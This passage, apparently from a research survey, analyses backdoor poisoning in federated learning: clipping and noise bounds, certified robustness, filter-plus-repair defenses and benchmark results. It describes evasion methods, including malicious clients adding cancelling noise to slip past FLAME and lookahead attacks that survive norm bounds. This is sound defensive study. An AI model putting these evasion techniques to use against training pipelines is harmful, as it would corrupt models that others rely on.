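MultiKrum's low values in this sweep are hard to reconcile with its 85.1% ASR on traffic signs in the main experiments, which used the same attack at a 15% share. The main experiments ran the attack for longer and reported the peak ASR, so a backdoor that took hold and then faded could explain the difference.

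## Clipping, noise and guarantees that shrink with each added attacker

A server can defend against malicious clients without identifying them by limiting how much any client can change the model. Norm clipping caps the length of every update, and random noise obscures the influence that remains. Both come with mathematical guarantees, but these weaken with each added attacker and usually cover only a small poisoning budget. In some experiments, these defenses also stopped attacks that no guarantee covers, but this is weaker evidence because a better attack with the same budget might succeed.

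### How far clipped updates can move the model

The server chooses a length $C$ and shortens every longer update to it without changing its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}(u) = \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u \rVert / C)}$$

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious and all clients have equal weight. A sum of vectors is never longer than the lengths of the vectors added together, so the malicious part of the average satisfies

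$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} \mathrm{clip}(u_k) \right\rVert \le \frac{mC}{n}$$

With ten clients, one attacker can shift the model by at most $0.1C$ per round and three by at most $0.3C$, however heavily they poison their data or scale their updates. This usually prevents model replacement in a single round. These limits are relative to a round in which the attackers send nothing. Relative to a round in which they behave honestly, $m$ attackers among $n$ clients can shift the model by up to $2mC/n$, since each might have sent an update of length $C$ in the opposite direction.

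Pushes in the same direction add up. Over a whole training run, the attackers' direct push is at most $C/n$ times the number of malicious updates. In the earlier example with 80 malicious updates and ten clients per round, this limit is $8C$. Clipping limits the size of each push but not the number of pushes, so the total still depends on how often attackers actually participate.

The direct push is not the whole effect either. Once the attackers have moved the model, honest clients start from different parameters and send different updates, which can widen the gap. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, include this in their analysis. Let $D_t$ be the distance after $t$ rounds between the poisoned model and the one that training would have produced without attackers, measured by adding up the absolute differences between parameters. Then

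$$D_t \le (1 + \lambda d c)\,D_{t-1} + \lambda\rho$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $\rho$ a limit on the attackers' push in one round. The constant $c$ limits how fast each coordinate of the gradient changes as the model changes. For a classifier with a single layer, $c$ is 1/4. Such a classifier has 7,840 weights if it sorts 28 × 28 images into ten classes, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the bound on the existing gap grows 197-fold every round. (The paper also gives a closed formula, but its proof uses an inequality that holds only for learning rates of at least 1.) The bound is valid but soon too large to be useful.

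Lowering $C$ reduces how far attackers can move the model in each round, but it also slows honest learning. The average update cannot be longer than $C$, so a model that has to travel a distance of $50C$ needs at least 50 rounds. Once $C$ is below the length of every honest update, attackers gain nothing by sending longer updates. Lowering $C$ further then shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so the attackers' share of the average stays the same.

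*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tight clipping bound can sharply reduce accuracy without stopping a backdoor. Each client clips the gradients of individual samples and adds noise before sending its update. With six malicious clients among 30 on handwritten digits, lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 62%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97% to 72%.

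### Attacks that respect the norm bound

In early experiments, clipping looked like a nearly sufficient defense. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attackers wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled copies of the same images.

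The attackers made up either 3.3% of clients (one in every round) or 0.33% (one every ten rounds). The attacks' success depended largely on this share and declined when it fell below 1%. Sun and colleagues then tested three norm bounds with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2.

| Norm bound $C$ | Largest push per round, $C/30$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
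| 3 | 0.10 | attack largely stopped, almost no loss of clean accuracy |
| 5 | 0.17 | not enough alone, but a little added noise helped |
| 10 | 0.33 | attack still worked |

Only the results in the middle column are proved. Sun and colleagues' results hold for the attack they used, and they warned that a better attack might exist under the same bound, particularly if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

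Clipping also worked less well on other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment, where a bound of 5 with a little noise lowered backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a bound of 10 without noise still left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70% on three backdoor tasks.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) built the kind of attack that Sun and colleagues had warned about. A malicious client simulates several future rounds of honest training, using its own clean data in place of everyone else's. It then chooses the update whose backdoor works best after the simulated rounds. Wen and colleagues compared this attack with an older one that considers only the current model. Both attackers faced the same norm bound and sent 100 malicious updates at random times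 during the first 500 of 2,000 rounds.

Those 100 updates were 0.5% of the 20,000 the server received. In one image-classification run, the new attack still had about 60% backdoor accuracy at the end of training, compared with 20% for the older one. Both attacks had the same limit on how far they could directly push the model, so the gain came from choosing a better direction, which norm clipping does not restrict.

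In the SparseFed defense, the server clips and averages the updates as usual, but applies only the $k$ largest parameter changes. It stores the rest and adds them to later rounds, so small changes that honest clients send repeatedly are eventually applied. Panda and colleagues reason that attackers mostly need to change parameters that the honest majority changes little, and those changes rarely make the top $k$. Attackers would need to make them larger to get them into the top $k$, but clipping prevents that.

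SparseFed replaces $d$ with $2k$ in the bound on $D_t$ and adds a term for the changes that the server holds back. For the single-layer classifier with $k = 100$, the bound's growth factor falls from 197 to 6 per round. That supports the idea behind the defense, but a bound that grows sixfold every round still guarantees little about a trained model.

The experimental results are much stronger than the bound. On the first three datasets below, 2% of 100,000 simulated devices were malicious, so about two attackers took part in each round of 100 devices. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, 1,000 of 35,000 devices were malicious, and each round used 35 devices. The figures give attack accuracy, the share of the attackers' chosen inputs that the model misclassified as intended.

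| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at length 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

(The FEMNIST attack turned 7s into 1s. The others taught the model wrong labels for 500 chosen images, without a trigger.)

Clipping failed partly because honest updates shrink as the model converges and the learning rate falls, while malicious clients can keep sending updates of length 5. A fixed bound that is tight early in training can therefore be very loose by the end.

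The accuracy SparseFed loses depends heavily on $k$. In a test without attackers, accuracy was 90.0% with no defense, 88.0% with clipping and 87.0% with SparseFed at $k = 50{,}000$, but only 79.8% at $k = 1{,}000$. Panda and colleagues report using $k = 1{,}000$ on the first three datasets in the table, so the low attack accuracies there may come with a larger loss of accuracy than the 3 points lost at $k = 50{,}000$.

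### Noise and the privacy of groups

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a random procedure can depend on any one participant. In the client-level version, the server clips each update to $C$, sums them, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter, and divides by $n$. One client can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect in the result.

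Formally, a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two sets of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in E] + \delta$$

$\epsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to the whole training run. Each round adds to the privacy loss, so longer training needs more noise for the same guarantee.

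To apply this to backdoors, let $E$ be the set of models that assign a particular triggered image to the attacker's target class. Suppose honest training produces such a model 1% of the time, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. An attacker who controls one client can raise that probability to at most about 1.6% plus $\delta$, whatever the client sends and however often it takes part.

For $k$ malicious clients, we can replace honest clients with malicious ones one at a time and apply the inequality at every step. After two steps, the probability is at most

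$$e^{\epsilon}(e^{\epsilon}p + \delta) + \delta = e^{2\epsilon}p + (1 + e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the probability under honest training. After $k$ steps, it is at most

$$e^{k\epsilon}\,p + \frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Both terms grow exponentially with the number of attackers. The next table uses $\epsilon = 0.5$, and its last column assumes $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.00001$.

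| Malicious clients | Factor on $p$ | Factor on $\delta$ | Limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 148 | 227 | none |

With ten attacking clients, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the privacy guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack, though the attack may still fail.

The small amounts of noise that preserve accuracy generally correspond to a very large $\epsilon$. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* concludes that the light noise in its replication gives participants no reasonable privacy protection, so the drop to 16% backdoor accuracy was only an empirical success. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that the backdoor still worked against clipping with noise once attackers made up 5% of the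 participants in a single round (50 of 1,000). Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it but also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

### Certifying a number of attackers

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to calculate how many malicious clients a prediction can withstand. They consider the model's average confidence in each class over many random training runs. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the top class and $F_B$ in the runner-up, with no attackers. The top class is certain to stay on top for any number of attackers below

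$$K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

The 2 is there because attackers can lower the confidence in the top class and raise it in the runner-up at the same time. The formula does not include the attackers' local poisoning rate, so a client that poisons one sample counts the same as one that sends an arbitrary update.

In their main digit experiment, Xie and colleagues could certify the model against at most about four malicious clients out of 200, or 2%. The task was only to tell 0 from 1, and the privacy parameters were $\epsilon$ about 0.63 and $\delta = 0.0029$.

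| Confidence in top class and runner-up | $K$ | Attackers certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 1 and 0 | 4.5 | 4 |

At these settings, $\delta$ rules out a certificate against five attackers even if the model is perfectly confident. A smaller $\epsilon$ raises the limit on certified attackers but requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence, so the number of certified attackers peaks at an intermediate $\epsilon$. That number also falls when clients hold different kinds of data, because the noisy model is then less accurate. Estimating the average confidence also takes a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to do it.

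They also proved a lower limit on the attacker's loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answers. If we ignore the $\delta$ term, $k$ attackers cannot reduce this loss below $e^{-k\epsilon}$ times its original value. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 14% of the original loss for four attackers and 0.7% for ten. In the experiments, attacks with many attackers did much less damage than the limit allows. Noise may therefore protect against more attackers than the certificate covers, but better attacks could also do damage closer to the limit.

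### When clients add the noise themselves

The client-level certificate requires a trusted server to clip the updates and add the noise. In sample-level privacy, each client clips and adds noise during its own training, so the certificate holds only if malicious clients add the noise as instructed. The same formulas apply, with the number of poisoned samples replacing the number of malicious clients. At an $\epsilon$ of about 0.4 on the digit task, Xie and colleagues could certify against up to about five malicious clients with client-level privacy but only about 12 poisoned samples with sample-level privacy, although the two federations differed in size.

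Li and colleagues tested clients that follow this instruction and clients that ignore it. In their digit experiment with 30 clients per round, $\epsilon$ was 5 per sample and malicious clients poisoned half their data. The table gives ASR with no other defense.

| Malicious clients per round | With the required noise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (6.7%) | 41% | 89% |
| 4 (13.3%) | 82% | 99.9% |
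| 6 (20%) | 97% | 99.95% |

The noise would look moderately effective in a test with only two attackers, but most of the protection disappears when there are four. The noise provided no useful certificate even against a single poisoned sample, because the factor for one sample at $\epsilon = 5$ is already 148, the same as for ten clients at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

Noise can also help malicious updates get past a filter. With six attackers, FLAME held the attack success rate (ASR) to 11% when the attackers added no noise, because their updates stood out, but ASR was 69% when they added noise. Li and colleagues propose an attack in which each malicious client draws random noise and subtracts the average of the group's draws. Every update then looks noisy, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates together. ASR under FLAME rose to 99.99%.

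### Certifying the size of a trigger

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify something different, namely how much the attackers can change each poisoned sample without changing the model's answer. CRFL works as follows:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates and then clips the parameters of the whole global model to a length $B$.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to those parameters before sending them out. In the last round it only clips.
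3. For testing, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and each input gets the class with the most votes.

The certificate for a test input is a radius. If the trigger changes each poisoned sample by less than this distance, the vote has the same winner as it would have had without the poisoning. For $R$ identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,r\,L}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\,\prod_t \left(2\Phi(B/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

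Each attacker has weight $a$ in the average, scales its update by a factor $\gamma$, and trains for $\tau$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$ and local poisoning rate $r$. $L$ limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The product runs over the rounds after the attack.

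The certified radius is inversely proportional to the number of attackers and to their local poisoning rate. If it is 2 for one attacker, it is 0.5 for four attackers and 0.25 for four attackers that each poison twice as much of their data. A 4 × 4 patch that turns black pixels white changes an image by a distance of 4 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), so the certificate would not cover it in any of these cases. If the vote is too close, there is no certificate.

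In the formula, honest rounds after the attack enlarge the radius, but the effect is usually tiny in practice. With $B/\sigma = 5$, 100 such rounds leave the radius almost unchanged. With $B/\sigma = 2$, they make it ten times as large, but in a classifier with 7,840 parameters the noise vector would then be about 44 times as long as the model's parameter vector.

CRFL's proof also assumes that all attackers strike in the same round and that each attacks only once. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to repeated attacks, but the theorem does not cover an attacker who contributes in 80 different rounds. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the experiments used single-layer classifiers. The value of $L$ in those experiments covers changes to the images but not to their labels, although most backdoor attacks change both.

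A server can still use CRFL's clipping and noise on a neural network, but the guarantee no longer applies. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this defense against F3BA, a stronger attack. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

Another way to certify predictions is to train many models, each on a random subset of clients, and take a vote over their predictions. Panda and colleagues point out that this works only if more than half of the possible subsets contain no attacker. With 10,000 clients and subsets of 100, that condition fails at 69 malicious clients, or 0.7%.

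More recent proofs may not cover backdoors. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the gap between the trained model's loss and the best achievable loss. Their method needs a server with trustworthy data and at least one honest client. A model with a backdoor can still have nearly optimal loss on ordinary inputs, so this kind of guarantee does not by itself limit ASR.

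## Why light and heavy poisoning defeat different defenses

Some defenses catch heavy poisoning but miss light poisoning, and others do the opposite, so a larger poisoning budget does not weaken every defense. Fenaux and colleagues attribute the difference to how far malicious updates lie from honest ones.

### Update deviation

Suppose $n$ clients take part in a round and $m$ of them, the set $M$, are malicious. Each client $k$ trains the global model and sends an update $u_k$. Honest clients train only on clean data, while malicious clients add backdoor samples. The update deviation is

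$$\delta = \lVert \bar{u}_H - \bar{u}_M \rVert_2, \qquad \bar{u}_H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n-m}\sum_{k \notin M} u_k\Big], \quad \bar{u}_M = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in M} u_k\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, so $\delta$ is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. This $\delta$ is unrelated to the $\delta$ of differential privacy. In a model with two parameters, an honest average of (0.3, 0.4) and a malicious average of (0.9, 1.2) give a deviation of 1. If the attackers multiply their updates by ten, the deviation rises to 14.5. A higher local poisoning rate generally raises the deviation too, because the backdoor samples have more influence on local training.

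Fenaux and colleagues sort defenses into two types. They count outlier detection, robust aggregation and norm clipping as part of the "anvil" type. These defenses should work better as a poisoned update deviates further from the honest ones. As long as honest clients are in the majority, a filter is more likely to discard a distant update. A rule that limits influence makes extra deviation useless, since a clipped update has the same effect whether it was twice or 100 times too long. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an extreme case in which attacks that reverse honest updates or replace them with random values are easy to remove because they deviate so much.

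A defense that rejects updates for deviating from the others can't reject every deviation, because honest clients also differ from one another. A poisoned update that deviates no more than honest ones do will usually pass.

The "hammer" is repair, which tries to remove the backdoor from the global model after aggregation. The server fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset, which Fenaux and colleagues write as

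$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the model after training on the clean data and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the repair. Suppose an attack has shifted one parameter, the backdoor works as long as the shift is at least 0.2, and clean training would undo the shift completely. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a shift of 0.4 shrinks to 0.16 and the backdoor stops working. A shift of 1.0 shrinks only to 0.4, so the backdoor survives. Removing it would take a $\gamma$ above 0.8, but strong repair pushes the whole model towards one trained on the small clean dataset alone, which is less accurate.

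In pruning, another kind of repair, the server deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, since these may respond to the trigger. Deleting too many also harms ordinary predictions. Fenaux and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning and pruning together to fail against large deviations, as each does alone, but they have not tested the combination.

Let $\delta_1$ be the deviation above which an anvil defense, such as a filter, stops the attack, and $\delta_2$ the deviation below which repair removes it. If the filter catches everything above 10 and repair handles everything below 4, an attacker can still succeed with a deviation between 4 and 10. The gap disappears if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

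### How strong the argument is

Fenaux and colleagues state as propositions that anvil defenses improve as the deviation grows and that repair improves as it shrinks. They derive the existence of the two thresholds from these propositions. They only conjecture that some pair of defenses leaves no gap.

The arguments for the propositions are informal. They do not provide a way to calculate either threshold or show how the thresholds depend on the spread of honest updates or the number of attackers. A deviation of 5 is conspicuous if honest updates differ by 1, but not if they differ by 10.

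The claim that every anvil defense has a threshold $\delta_1$ also seems too strong. It is plausible for a filter that discards distant updates, but clipping and medians only limit the effect of such updates, and the remaining effect can still be enough to implant a backdoor. In Fenaux and colleagues' own experiments, very large updates from two of 20 clients defeated a median-based rule.

Distance also leaves out direction, which is how Wen and colleagues' attack outlasted an older one under the same norm bound.

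This matters for a third proposition, that the best attack on an anvil defense is also the best attack on that defense combined with repair. The reasoning is that the largest deviation that gets through is also the hardest to repair, so the attacker always wants it. But if some directions survive fine-tuning better than others, an attacker could do better with a smaller deviation in a more durable direction.

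### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Fenaux and colleagues tested existing defenses against an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and its settings, sees every honest update before sending its own, and coordinates all the malicious clients. Real attackers will rarely know this much, but the assumption follows the practice in cryptography, where a design that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

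The main tests trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defense. A defense appears to count as broken when the attack success rate (ASR) is above 50%. The results are averages of three runs.

| Defense | Malicious clients needed | ASR / clean accuracy at that number | ASR / clean accuracy with eight |
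|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% / 83.0% | 100.0% / 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% / 79.0% | 98.7% / 82.2% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% / 87.9% | 100.0% / 86.3% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% / 78.9% | 100.0% / 79.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% / 83.5% | 100.0% / 84.3% |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% / 83.8% | 100.0% / 84.6% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% / 82.2% | 98.3% / 80.1% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% / 76.2% | 99.3% / 78.6% |

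(Median-of-means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages. The repeated version does this ten times. Multi-Metrics scores each model by three measures of its distance from the others and keeps the best 30%.)

Clean accuracy stayed between 76% and 88%, so it would not have exposed these attacks. FLAME did much worse than in its original tests, where it held ASR at 0% as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious. Those tests did not include an attacker who could see the honest updates and adapt to them. Still, FLAME's ASR was only just above 50% with two attackers, and came close to 100% only with more.

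Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defenses but tested only seven. They expect the other six defenses to fail as well because those rely on similar principles.

### Combining a filter with repair

They then added fine-tuning to each anvil defense. One existing method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during fine-tuning. It often destroyed federated models by making gradients explode, so they clipped the gradients. The server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than the average client held. Having more clean data helped little.

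| Defense combined with fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed, before → after | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 → more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 → more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 → more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 → 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 → 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 → 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

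Fenaux and colleagues describe the first three combinations as undefeated, but this depends on the 50% threshold. With Multi-Metrics, the trigger still worked on more than a third of the inputs, which would be a serious failure in most applications. FLAME with fine-tuning had the lowest ASR, but with eight attackers its clean accuracy was about five points lower than without fine-tuning.

ASR also stayed below 50% for the same three combinations in two other settings with eight attackers. When clients held uneven shares of CIFAR-10, ASR ranged from 13% to 38% and clean accuracy from 70% to 74%. On handwritten digits, ASR ranged from 12% to 37%, with clean accuracy near 98%. Older attacks that did not adapt to the defense reached an ASR of only 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10, except for model replacement, which reached 22% against Krum with fine-tuning.

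These results support the conjecture but do not prove that the gap is closed. The attacks on the combinations appear to be those designed for the anvil defenses, and the third proposition is the only reason to think they are the strongest available. An attack designed to survive fine-tuning might do better.

The server also has trouble deciding when to stop fine-tuning, because it cannot measure ASR without knowing the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues stopped at the pass with the highest clean accuracy. In their tests of the three best combinations, ASR at that pass was always below 50%.

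### When heavier poisoning is easier to catch

The theory predicts that an attacker who poisons more of each client's data may be easier to detect. DeepSight's original tests fit this prediction. The defense missed every malicious update at a local poisoning rate of 5% but caught all of them at the highest rates.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) reports a similar pattern for its defense, FeRA. The server runs each client's model on 64 images and examines the network's internal outputs. FeRA relies on the observation that backdoor training makes these outputs vary less than ordinary training does. It cuts suspicious clients' updates to a tenth of their size. The test used the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round.

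| Local poisoning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 90.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls each time the poisoning rate rises, but the differences are small. In another test in the paper, three runs with the same settings gave 1.4%, 1.5% and 2.4%, so the decline from 20% to 50% poisoning could be chance. Only the 3.3% at 10% poisoning stands out, and that figure, from the paper's table, conflicts with its text, which gives a range of 1.2% to 1.5% for poisoning rates of 10% to 40%. FeRA kept ASR low at every rate, so an attacker would gain little from poisoning lightly.

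Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* for models that contain a simulated quantum circuit. Malicious clients replace part of this circuit during training, and the "poisoning ratio" is the probability that they do so in a given round. According to the paper, a higher ratio strengthens the malicious training but moves the updates further from honest ones, making them harder to get past a filter. After trying several values with 20% of clients malicious, the researchers settled on a ratio of 0.9.

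This is weak evidence about backdoors because the experiments measure lost accuracy, not attack success rate. The damage also does not rise steadily with the number of attackers. In one attack on handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93% to 41% with one malicious client out of 20, but only to 75% with two and 80% with six. Detection cannot explain this pattern because the server used plain averaging. The paper attributes it partly to the uneven data.

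Two other papers describe similar trade-offs. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025), summarizing earlier work on split triggers, notes that attackers need more poisoned samples to keep the attack success rate high, which makes the attack more visible when the server combines the updates. Zhao and colleagues found that in vertical federated learning, more effective attacks produced malicious embeddings that were easier to separate from clean ones.

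A defense can also work without comparing updates. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features. They give an image classifier a small extra branch that connects the input almost directly to the output, train both parts together, and then delete the branch. Early in training, the branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network, which suggests that it learned the backdoor first.

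The main network could still learn the backdoor during further training, so Zhu and colleagues add penalties that push the main network and the shortcut towards different internal features and different predictions. They also weight the two predictions by their uncertainty. This gives the main network more weight on samples the shortcut already classifies confidently, so it can learn any ordinary images among them. The method needs no clean data, and they report good results against ten attacks.

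The shortcut defense was tested on single models whose trainer controls the whole process. In federated learning, the server could ask clients to train with the shortcut, but it could not check whether malicious clients did so. The defense depends on whether the shortcut learns the trigger before the main network does, not on update deviation.

### Light and heavy attacks in BackFed

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues provides the clearest comparison of light and heavy attacks. In its image experiments, 10% of clients were malicious and poisoned 20 of every 64 local training samples (31%). The light attack ran for 300 rounds, and malicious clients sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them. In the heavy attack, malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled up their updates. Both attacks used a fixed patch as the trigger and began after the model had converged.

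The table gives ASR for each attack on CIFAR-10 and the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. For the light attack, ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Clean accuracy comes from separate FEMNIST runs without attackers.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, light | CIFAR-10, heavy | FEMNIST, light | FEMNIST, heavy | FEMNIST, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
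| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 68.9% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 73.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 27.9% |

(RFA uses a median of whole updates instead of separate parameters. Robust Learning Rate reverses the step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.)

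The trimmed mean almost completely stopped the heavy attack but did worse than plain averaging against the light one. Dao and colleagues explain that the median and trimmed mean easily exclude scaled updates but fail to exclude lightly poisoned ones, which differ too little from ordinary updates.

These rules can even help a light attack. For example, suppose nine honest clients send evenly spaced values from −0.04 to 0.04 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends either 0.03 or 0.30. The trimmed mean removes the lowest and highest values before averaging.

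| Malicious value | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Without the attacker, the average, median and trimmed mean would all be zero. The median and trimmed mean limit the effect of the attacker's large value, but the small value shifts them slightly more than it shifts the average. Small shifts like this can build up over hundreds of rounds.

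Krum shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues attribute its failure against the heavy attack to scaled updates that are far from the honest ones but close to each other. This requires several malicious clients in the same round. The paper describes Krum as reliable against the light attack, but ASR under Krum was 96.5% on FEMNIST when the trigger was a set of unusual images instead of a patch.

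Filters that discard whole updates did little better on CIFAR-10. Only 4% of the updates that FLAME removed were malicious, and it caught 12% of the malicious ones. For DeepSight, 7% of the removed updates were malicious, and it caught 10% of the malicious ones. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates should be malicious on average, so a filter that removed updates at random would have removed a higher proportion of malicious ones. The lightly poisoned updates probably looked more normal than many honest ones, because the clients held uneven data. The attack success rate was 84% with FLAME and 68% with DeepSight.

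MultiKrum was the best filter on CIFAR-10, with 83% on both measures and an ASR of 12%, but it used the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. On FEMNIST, MultiKrum caught only 26% of the malicious updates, while DeepSight caught 94%.

Several defenses also reduced accuracy considerably. Robust Learning Rate had some of the lowest ASRs, but it lowered clean accuracy on FEMNIST by 47 percentage points. FoolsGold lowered it by 65 points, the median by 21, and the trimmed mean by only 4. Among the filters, DeepSight reduced accuracy by about 1 point and FLAME by about 2. BackdoorIndicator, which checks how each model handles unusual data, reduced it by 13.5 points and removed 99% of updates in rounds with no attackers.

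On CIFAR-10, the IBA attack, which optimizes its trigger, reached a 100% attack success rate against every aggregation rule tested except Robust Learning Rate, which held it to 61%. But the trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had begun poisoning. This suggests that much of the success of such attacks comes from the trigger itself, and filtering updates cannot prevent that part.

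### Server settings and client sampling

The server can also slow an attack by lowering its learning rate, the fraction of each round's average that it applies. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate let the backdoor develop faster and reach a higher ASR, but it also faded quickly once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

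The earlier dilution model predicts this pattern if the server learning rate scales both how fast the backdoor is implanted and how fast it erodes. With $s = 0.5$, $d = 0.05$ and 10% malicious updates, the steady state is 0.5 at any server learning rate. At a rate of 1, the backdoor gets halfway to that level in about seven rounds and loses half its strength in 14 honest rounds. At 0.1, these times are about 69 and 138 rounds. A low rate therefore helps against a short attack but not against one that lasts hundreds of rounds.

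The server's rate also complicates comparisons between defenses. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defense that has this setting, so some differences in ASR may come from the rate instead of the aggregation rule.

How the server samples clients also affects the attack's strength. With random sampling and plain averaging, the split-trigger attack reached 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the complete trigger. On FEMNIST it reached only 0.2%, compared with 65%. When the attackers took part together, as in the original paper, the split-trigger attack was stronger and lasted longer.

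Sharing one poisoned dataset among malicious clients also affected attacks designed to last, such as Neurotoxin. When the clients used different datasets, their updates tended to point in different directions and change different parameters. The attackers' advantage therefore depended on whether they shared a dataset, which many papers do not report.

Errors in published code can distort comparisons too. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for the A3FL attack allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and correcting this weakened the attack significantly. The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculated distances in its version of the DeepSight defense, which made DeepSight look worse at finding malicious updates.

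### More poison per client or more malicious clients

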